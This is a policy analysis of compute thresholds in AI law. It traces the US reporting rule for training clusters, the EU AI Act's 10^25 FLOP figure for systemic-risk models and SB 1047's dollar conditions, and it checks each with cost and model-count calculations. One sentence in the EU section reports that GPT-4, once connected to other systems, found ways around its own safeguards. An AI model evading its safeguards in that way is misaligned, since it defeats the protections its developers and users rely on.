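Dropping the single-data-centre condition closed a loophole. Morrison Foerster had predicted that some companies would build clusters just under the threshold, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under American export limits. Under the order's wording, a company could have put 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centres and, counting 16-bit operations, reported neither. Companies may also use several sites for reasons unrelated to reporting; Pilz and colleagues expect electricity shortages to push developers towards spreading out a training run in this way.

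Under the draft, companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range is wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, although the confidentiality of the answers may have kept BIS from being more precise. BIS also wrote that the 10^26 threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so any company already over a threshold had probably crossed the one for clusters. It estimated that reporting would take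 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

BIS asked for comments on the figures and on the timetable. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024) that compute thresholds in general could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. This is a fair objection to the 10^26 figure but a weak one to 10^20, because few open-source projects own a cluster of that size. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no adequate justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones, while MIRI (2024) expected that BIS might need reports more often than quarterly as AI began to speed up AI research. The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to collect more information about hardware than the draft required. Its response, *BIS Rule for Establishment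 of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), recommended a chip registry to track large collections of chips.

The Chamber's proposal would have undermined the rule. Pilz and colleagues found that leading clusters were growing 2.5-fold a year, so a yearly report could miss most of a cluster's construction. And 330 hours of paperwork is a small burden for the owner of hardware worth billions of dollars.

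### California's copy and the end of the federal rule

A California bill used the cluster figure before BIS had published its draft. The March 2024 version of Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 defined a computing cluster by the same 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill's definition did not require the machines to be in one data centre.

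Wiener's bill attached different duties to the number. Operators of clusters would have had to check on any customer who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. They would also have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to shut everything down in an emergency. These duties depend less on a cluster threshold than the federal ones did, because the customer's use of compute already triggers them. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

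The federal rule was still a proposal when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In a second order, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the fate of the proposed rules "uncertain".

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still considers the order an important precedent because it showed that governments can run a reporting system based on compute and that cloud companies can take part. That assessment seems generous, since the system produced only one survey and a draft. Ansari concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had a reason to mislead the government.

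### The threshold and the clusters companies built

In March 2025, two months after the revocation, the largest cluster known to Pilz and colleagues was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and could perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, twice the threshold. Projecting back from Colossus, with performance growing 2.5-fold a year, gives roughly 5 × 10^19 for the largest cluster in October 2023, when Biden signed the order. On that estimate, the threshold was about twice the speed of the largest existing cluster in 16-bit arithmetic and about equal to its speed in 8-bit. Like the 10^26 figure, it was set at or slightly above the frontier.

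Tripling the figure would have served no purpose, because even Colossus would have been exempt. A threshold of 3 × 10^19, or about 30,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, would have been better. It would have covered any cluster able to train a 10^26-operation model in about three months, and the owners would still have been companies spending around a billion dollars on hardware. Covering small clusters as well would take a much lower threshold, such as the one in MIRI's treaty proposal, which requires registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Biden's officials could have corrected the figure without a new order. In September 2024 they used that power to adjust the networking speed, but they did not specify whether the operations were 16-bit or 8-bit, which left a twofold uncertainty about who had to report.

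If the growth that Pilz and colleagues measured up to early 2025 has continued, the largest cluster in December 2026 runs at about 10^21 operations per second. That is ten times the threshold, and enough to perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 40% utilisation. The researchers project 2 × 10^22 by 2030 on the same trend. The threshold would therefore need raising if it is meant to single out the largest clusters, but not if it is meant to find every machine that can train a model using 10^26 operations, because the speed needed to do that in a given number of days does not change as other clusters grow.

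## The European Union's 10^25 figure

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for model developers on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. Ten days before EU negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, their draft still set the threshold at 10^26.

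### The search for a dividing line

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a kind of product safety law. How strict the rules were depended on a system's purpose, so software that ranks job applicants faced more duties than a video game. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because people use it for almost anything. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the deal on the Act, describes how the EU's institutions tried to adapt the proposal. The member states' governments adopted their negotiating position days after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and postponed the details of any rules for general-purpose systems. The European Parliament took a tougher position in June 2023, with duties for developers of foundation models of any size. Neither position contained a compute threshold.

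Spain, which chaired the governments' side of the talks in late 2023, proposed tiers, with light duties for every developer and heavier ones for the most capable or most widely used models. The negotiators then needed a criterion for separating the tiers. Google (2023) argued in an October paper that computing operations, training data and user numbers were all unsuitable, and preferred a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. *AI Act Trilogue*, from RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, instead asked negotiators to define frontier models by compute, at least at first, and referred them to the appendix of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had given 10^26 as an example.

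The talks nearly failed in November. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, now wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

On 1 December a group at Stanford University argued that governments should scrutinise a model because of its effect on society, so the upper tier should instead depend on measures such as the number of paying customers, users or applications built on the model (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The group named no figure, partly because companies published little about who used their models. It wanted the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, to choose one and be able to change it quickly.

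The Stanford criterion would have covered modest models with very many users, which a compute threshold misses. Its weakness is that nobody can count a model's users before its release.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

The 10^26 draft is in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note dated 28 November. Under a second, independent trigger, the law would presume that a model mattered enough for the upper tier if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. By 6 December, the date of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the drafters had changed both triggers and much of the surrounding text.

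| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that puts a model in the upper tier | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| 10,000 business users | enough on its own | no longer in the article |
| Who must evaluate models by standard protocols | developers of all general-purpose models | developers in the upper tier only |
| When a developer must notify the Commission | within two weeks of crossing the threshold | also within two weeks of learning that it will |
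| How the Commission can change the number | implementing act | delegated act |

The drafters published no reason for either compute figure. They probably copied 10^26 from the order Biden had signed four weeks earlier, which used the same number. The figure of 10,000 business users probably came from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that uses it to help identify the largest online platforms.

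It is also not public who proposed 10^25. The December draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so Commission staff are the most likely source, though Parliament's negotiators wanted wide coverage and could have asked for the figure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports, citing a study by The Future Society, a think tank, that negotiators debated values from 10^21 to 10^26. A threshold of 10^21 would have extended the law's presumption of systemic risk to GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model.

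The other changes in the table suggest why the number fell. Under the November draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was below the compute threshold, but it probably had enough business customers to qualify for the upper tier through the second trigger. Once the drafters removed that trigger, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the tier empty until the Commission designated a model individually. They had also moved the duty to evaluate models into that tier, so without a lower threshold no developer would automatically have had to evaluate its models.

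An empty tier would also have conflicted with the Act's definitions. Both drafts defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumed that models trained with compute above a threshold had them. With the threshold at 10^26, GPT-4, the most advanced model on the market, would not have been presumed to have them. These reasons are all inferred, but they explain the tenfold cut better than a new discovery about danger, since none came to light that week.

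The business-user figure remained, but only as one of the criteria the Commission may consider when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The other criteria include test results and the number of end users.

### What the Commission said about the number

The Commission held a press briefing on 11 December, the Monday after the deal. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, says that officials described the criterion as a way to include important generative models, but apparently had not discussed whether any existing model met it. An official said that companies were "best placed to make this assessment" and that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind".

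The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page of questions and answers from about the same day, gives a much more specific explanation. It justifies 10^25 as a threshold that captures the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". The Commission reasoned that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough, so they could pose systemic risks and it was reasonable to ask more of their developers.

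The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Officials may have been cautious at the briefing because OpenAI and Google had not published their training compute, so outsiders' estimates were the only evidence. The written answer is the more believable account of the threshold's purpose, because the negotiators had just lowered the threshold from well above those estimates to just below them. A Bloomberg report of 9 December, *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023), had already described the deal as limiting how the advanced ChatGPT model could operate.

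So the Commission meant its line to catch the best existing models, whereas American officials reportedly wanted theirs to leave existing models alone.

The European Commission called FLOP a "first proxy" for capability and said the 10^25 figure could move up or down. *Recital 111*, the passage in the Act's preamble on classifying models, also treats compute as one approximation of capability and calls for an initial threshold that officials adjust as technology changes. The Commission's later question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the threshold is meant to "single out the most advanced models" as the state of the art evolves.

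None of these texts explains why the line should be at 10^25 rather than somewhat higher or lower, but the exact figure mattered more for this purpose than it had in Washington. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10^25), which Google announced on 6 December, the date of the revised draft. It also includes Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25, and the estimates Gupta and colleagues list for Claude 2 and Falcon-180B, both just under 4 × 10^24.

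| Threshold (FLOP) | Which of these five models exceeded it in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | all five |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with Inflection-2 exactly on the line |
| 3 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| 10^26 | none |

For the stated purpose, 10^25 was the right power of ten and almost the only round number that worked. A threshold three times higher would have excluded GPT-4, the model the Commission named first, and one a third as high would have included models from a second tier of developers.

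### Hacker's objection that the line was too high

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, responded two days after the deal in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023). He welcomed the duties in the upper tier but thought too few models would face them. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded 10^25. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard.

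Hacker's count was right. The only 2023 models on Epoch AI's list of those above the threshold are GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2. The disagreement was about the purpose of the upper tier. Hacker believed that models trained with 10^24 FLOP already carried safety and cybersecurity risks that governments could not leave to self-regulation. But the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a danger that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share does not obviously count.

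The evidence from GPT-4 supports Hacker's criticism of that limit. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds that most of the risks OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4, from disinformation to help with weapons, had already been identified in smaller predecessors. The new risk came from connecting the model to other systems, which let it find ways around its own safeguards. If most of the known risks began below 10^25, a threshold there tracks how advanced a model is more closely than how dangerous it is.

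Hacker also argued that smaller developers could afford the stricter rules. He cited The Future Society's estimate that compliance would account for roughly 1% of total development costs even for a model at 10^24. But chip time for a run of that size cost around a million dollars, and 1% of that would pay for very little testing. The estimate makes sense only if salaries, data and failed experiments bring total costs to many times the price of the final run.

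Hacker's proposals for open models went furthest. He recommended banning the open release of "quite highly-performing" models, with 10^23 FLOP as his example, because anyone who downloads a model can easily remove its safety training. A ban at that level would have covered Falcon-180B, which was already available for download, and Google's small Gemma-7B, released two months later. The negotiators chose a much milder rule, which exempts developers of open models from some of the paperwork unless their models are in the upper tier.

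### Clark's prediction that the line would catch many more firms

In March 2024 Jack Clark made nearly the opposite complaint. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which in 2026 proposed 10^25 for American law. His blog post, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converts both thresholds into dollars. He assumed that an H100 chip working in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation performs 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.9 × 10^18 per hour:

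10^25 ÷ (2.9 × 10^18) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the computing for 10^25 FLOP costs $6.9 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the cost to about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. He wrote that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that these included the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated".

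The cost estimate is on the low side. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, would get about half the speed and pay about $21 million. In later questions and answers, the Commission put the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros. But Clark's guess about Mistral was probably right. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, though this estimate is based on the model's reported cost. Mistral, which according to Stanford CRFM had been one of the loudest critics of the Act's burden on developers, probably had a model in the upper tier less than three months after the deal.

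### How many models are above 10^25

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute. They came from 12 developers:

- five American companies besides Google: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia
- Google, which alone had six models on the list
- Inflection, an American start-up with two
- three Chinese companies: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu
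- Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

The Commission had named two models from two companies in December 2023. Within 18 months there were about 16 times as many models and six times as many companies, so Clark's prediction held up well, though less dramatically for companies. The Commission may not have expected the list to stay at two, since it described only the situation at the time of the deal.

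The legal burden was also lighter than the count suggests. The Act applies only to models on the EU market, and some of these 12 developers may not offer their models in the EU. One of the 33 models, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

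Counts of these models differ mainly because developers have stopped publishing compute figures. Epoch AI classes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. It estimates many models' compute from their test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute is known. Twelve of the 33 estimates are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it, so its data are consistent with any count from the low twenties to 55.

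*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from a similar count of about 30 public models above 10^25 in April 2025. Its median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. The median implies growth of nearly 60% a year. This forecast may be too low, since Epoch AI projects around 30 models above even 10^26 by the start of 2027.

Hacker and Clark were both right, but about different dates. The threshold covered hardly any companies on the day of the deal, and a year and a half later it covered most of those training large models. A factor of three is too large to dismiss as rounding here, because a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have halved the number of developers covered in mid-2025, from 12 to 6, and left out Mistral.

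Two provisions make it less important that the threshold has fallen behind the most advanced models. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not match those models, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop. Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while Grok-3 took about 40 times as much, so Huawei would have a reasonable case if it sold the model in Europe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the first argument. This matters less than determining who is regulated, but a developer still needs time and lawyers to prepare its case.

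### Two smaller figures from July 2025

The negotiators gave no compute figure for the lower tier. The Act says only that a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks. Recital 98 adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. Developers wanted something more definite before their duties began in August 2025, so on 18 July the Commission published guidelines, which also explain how to count training compute.

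Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission explains on its page about the guidelines that developers typically use this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large data set, and that these kinds of output are flexible enough to serve many different tasks. A weather-forecasting model would not meet the test however large it was. The test is only indicative, so a model above 10^23 FLOP may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

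The calculation behind 10^23 can be checked with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

A billion-parameter model would need 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 times as many parameters. The figure is therefore generous to small developers. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the drafts, shows that a working paper published for consultation that spring had suggested a stricter figure of 10^22, or 1.7 trillion tokens. The lower figure fits recital 98 better if "a large amount of data" means an ordinary amount for a language model, and the higher one does if it means the largest data sets in use by 2025.

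Small firms can afford a training run of 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $70,000, and the duties at that level are correspondingly light. Developers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model openly can skip most of the documentation.

The second figure in the guidelines concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Thousands of firms fine-tune existing models, and the Commission did not want to treat each of them as the developer of a new one. A company therefore takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only what it changed and the new data it used.

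A threshold of one third allows far more computation for modifying a large model than a small one. For a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train, a third is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs around $23,000 at the same prices. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. A company could spend over ten million dollars adapting that model without becoming its legal provider.

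The Commission's stated reason was that the large majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without much regulation. That supports a high fraction, but not specifically a third. A quarter or a half would probably have exempted nearly all the same firms, because ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny share of the original compute. The figure also gives little protection against misuse. Hacker had warned that people can easily remove a downloaded model's safety training, and doing so takes far less than a third of its training compute. The Act addresses that danger earlier, by requiring the original developer of a systemic-risk model to assess the risks before releasing it.

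### Changing the 10^25 threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a regulation that it writes itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. The governments originally preferred an implementing act, which would have given them more influence and Parliament less. The Council's note of 28 November shows Spain preparing to accept delegated acts in some cases to get a deal. The figure is easier to change than an ordinary law but harder to change than Biden's placeholder, which a single department could replace.

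The Commission says in one set of answers that it "may" update the threshold, change its value or introduce additional thresholds, but on the page about the guidelines it says that it "must" adjust the figure when necessary to keep up with technology. It does not say on either page how many models would be too many.

The best-argued case for a higher figure rests on Erben and colleagues' target of covering the top 10 to 20 models. Epoch AI's list already had 33 by mid-2025, and a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered at most 19 of them. But any new fixed number would soon need replacing too. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at one tenth of the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models each year until 2028, close to Erben and colleagues' target. A drawback for developers is that one rival's enormous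 training run can change which of their models are covered.

The case against raising the threshold is that a model with GPT-4's abilities takes much less compute to train now than it did in 2023, and that the Commission regulated GPT-4 because nobody understood what it could do. If nobody understands such models yet, a higher threshold would exempt models like those that worried the Commission when it chose 10^25. If testing since then has shown that they are safe enough, the Commission could raise the threshold and cite the results.

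The EU has since reopened the Act for other reasons. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) traces the package to calls from the member states' leaders and to reports on European competitiveness by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, its main effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The deadline moves from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as employment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products.

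The postponement applies to AI systems with particular uses and does not change the 10^25 presumption for models. No delegated act is known to have changed it either. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, when the threshold was still the figure from December 2023.

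## 2024: the $100 million and $10 million figures in California's SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to test whether their models could help cause a catastrophe, write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the models down. At first it used only the 10^26 figure from Biden's order to decide which models it covered. In June Wiener added a second condition, that the computing cost more than $100 million, and in August he exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning another developer's model. He wanted the dollar figures to reassure startups and open-source developers. But because computing keeps getting cheaper, the $100 million condition would also have let developers use more of it each year without falling under the law.

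### How the definition of a covered model changed

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that met either of two tests. The first was training with more than 10^26 operations. The second was training with enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". In March, the first test had also included the words "in 2024", which seemed to limit the law to models trained that year. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the words in the first test were left over from earlier drafting.

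Better methods achieve the same abilities with less compute each year, and the performance test allowed for this. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold by a formula for the same reason. But developers would have had to compare their models with one that did not yet exist, since Epoch AI's data contain no model above 10^26 before Grok-3 in February 2025.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a different complaint from startups and their investors, who expected many models to pass 10^26 before long and feared that the performance test would eventually cover small models too. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports that this opposition grew in May. The large companies' trade groups had opposed the bill since February.

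At a town hall on 30 May, Wiener answered, "We're not looking to cover startups," and added that the same went for people who build smaller models, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He then announced the $100 million condition. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said at the same event that the definition was aimed at companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their models".

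The version the California Legislature published on 5 June contained the new condition and dropped the performance test. It also set the first figure for fine-tuning, and that figure changed twice that summer.

| Version | Training a new model | Fine-tuning a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | more than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | no figure |
| 5 June | more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | more than 25% of the original compute |
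| Committee amendments, 18 June | as on 5 June | at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text, August | as on 5 June | at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

Another exemption for smaller developers ended in June. Earlier versions of the bill excused a developer from most of the duties if it showed in advance that its model would be no more capable than one already known to lack dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could show this about a model that had not yet been trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed and removed the exemption (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024), so the thresholds alone determined which developers had to comply.

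Senator Scott Wiener did not explain publicly why he chose $100 million rather than $50 million or $200 million, but his office's press release introducing the bill suggests a reason. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* stated that systems at the 10^26 threshold "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". A footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation* had given a similar estimate in 2023. The amendment therefore seems to have turned the office's own cost estimate into a legal condition. If the estimate was right, the new condition exempted no model that the 10^26 threshold would have covered, and its only benefit to startups was that they could understand the number.

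### Converting operations into dollars

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work, how much of that speed the developer achieves and what the chips cost to rent. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming 40% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour, the calculation for 10^26 operations is:

- useful speed: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 operations per second
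- work done in an hour: 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations
- chip-hours needed: 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69.4 million
- cost: 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much, or about $14 million.

Clark's March estimates, which assumed 8-bit arithmetic, were half as high, at $69 million for 10^26 operations and $6.9 million for 10^25, before his allowance for failed runs. He also estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million on the older A100 chip, at 60% utilisation and $0.80 an hour, again before failed runs. He based the 60% on anecdotes, and it looks optimistic compared with the 41% that Meta achieved on its H100s. At 40%, the A100 figure would be $178 million.

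The next table shows the cost, in millions of dollars, of 10^26 operations on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The cost in 8-bit arithmetic is half as much.

| Rent per chip-hour | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 93 | 69 | 56 |
| $2 | 185 | 139 | 111 |
| $3 | 278 | 208 | 167 |
| $4 | 370 | 278 | 222 |

Including the choice of arithmetic, the cost of a 10^26-operation run ranges from $28 million to $370 million, a factor of 13. Wiener's office was right about developers who used 16-bit arithmetic and paid at least $2 an hour. But an efficient developer using 8-bit arithmetic at the same rent could already do the run for less than $100 million when the office made its claim.

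### Average cloud prices

The final text of SB 1047 required developers to calculate a model's training cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The same rule therefore applied to Google, which owns its chips, and to a startup that rents them. A company could work out before training whether a model would cross the threshold, and could not avoid crossing it through creative accounting or a special discount.

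The rule also partly answers an objection from Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the firm's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, he asked whether training cost included researchers' salaries, data purchases and earlier training runs. Salaries and data did not count, because the bill included only the cost of computing power. The definition did not settle whether earlier runs counted.

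The bill left it to the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the average price, without specifying whether to average list prices or the much lower prices in long contracts. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost $100 million at $2.88 an hour. A developer just above 10^26 operations would therefore have been covered at an average of $3 and exempt at $2, the bulk price that Clark assumed, and would have had an obvious reason to prefer the lower average.

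### The effect of requiring both conditions

A model had to meet both conditions, so the higher threshold decided whether the bill covered it. In mid-2024, at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million bought about 7.2 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 10^26 threshold was higher. In 8-bit arithmetic the same money bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the dollar threshold was already the higher one.

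Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If rents had fallen at the same rate, $100 million would have bought more than 10^26 operations of 16-bit training after about ten months, in spring 2025. It would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations in December 2026 and about 8 × 10^26 by mid-2030. These figures are rough, since rents also depend on how scarce chips are, but the direction is clear. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million would all have been exempt.

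The June amendment therefore reversed the direction in which the law's compute threshold would have moved over time. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. At that rate, the April version would have covered models trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by mid-2026. The June version would have started at about 1.6 × 10^26, some 14 times higher. MultiState reports that supporters of regulation thought the change weakened both the bill's purpose and its staying power, and these figures support their view.

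The largest developers would still have been covered. The computing used in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year, much faster than chips get cheaper, so the cost of the largest run keeps rising. If new dangers appear first in the most expensive models, $100 million is a reasonable threshold for finding them. The threshold works less well once other developers catch up. On the same estimates, cheaper chips and better methods together cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about 4.5-fold a year. An ability that first took $1 billion of computing could be reached for less than $100 million about 18 months later, by companies with no duties under the bill.

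The California Legislature also tied the $100 million to the state's consumer price index, so the figure would have risen with inflation each year from January 2026. At 3% inflation it would have risen by about $3 million a year, which is small compared with the fall in computing costs but would have exempted slightly more models. Indexing makes sense if the purpose is to spare companies below a certain size, but if it is to cover every model above a certain level of ability, the figure should have fallen along with computing costs.

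The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had amended the bill to let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, update the compute figures from 2027. The committee thought that a 10^25 model might one day be capable of serious harm, or that 10^26 models might prove "completely harmless" and no longer worth testing. But the agency could not change the $100 million figure. The committee conceded that the legislature might have to pass another law if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

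In practice the agency could have raised the threshold but not lowered it. If it had cut the compute figure to 10^25 in 2027 after finding that models of that size could help make weapons, a 10^25 run would have cost around $5 million by then, so those models would not have met the $100 million condition. Wiener later gave control of the compute figures to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, with the same restriction.

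A dollar figure three times higher or lower would have made a considerable difference. A $300 million condition would have immediately raised the effective threshold to about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. With a $30 million condition, 10^26 operations would have remained the deciding threshold until about 2028, even for 16-bit training, giving the agency some time to respond to new evidence. The lower figure would still have exempted almost every startup, but it would have been harder to explain briefly to the public.

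### The fine-tuning figures

Many startups build products by fine-tuning models that larger companies have released openly. Both groups wanted to know when legal responsibility for a modified model would pass from the larger company to the startup. The first threshold, set in June, was fine-tuning with 25% of the compute used to train the original model.

Two weeks later, the committee replaced the percentage with 3 × 10^25 operations. In its analysis, the committee notes that this is nearly a third of 10^26, but does not explain why a fixed number is better than a percentage. One likely reason is that a startup can count its own operations, whereas many developers keep the training compute of their models secret. However, a fixed number becomes a smaller share of the original model's training compute as models grow. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 is 6%.

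The committee doubted its own figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would have had to guarantee that its model would stay safe after any fine-tuning below that threshold, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It compared a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first number is 65 million times the second. The committee hoped that the agency would correct the threshold once researchers knew how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

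In August Wiener added the $10 million condition. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it was meant to protect open-source developers permanently, because no agency could change the figure and "smaller fine-tuning runs will never produce obligations under the bill". A developer also had to spend the whole amount itself, so others' earlier fine-tuning of a downloaded model did not count.

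When it entered the bill, the $10 million condition exempted practically nobody. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $21 million in 8-bit, so anyone who reached the compute figure would have spent well over $10 million. But the condition guaranteed that if the agency later cut the compute figure, to 10^24 for example, a startup spending $1 million on fine-tuning would still be exempt.

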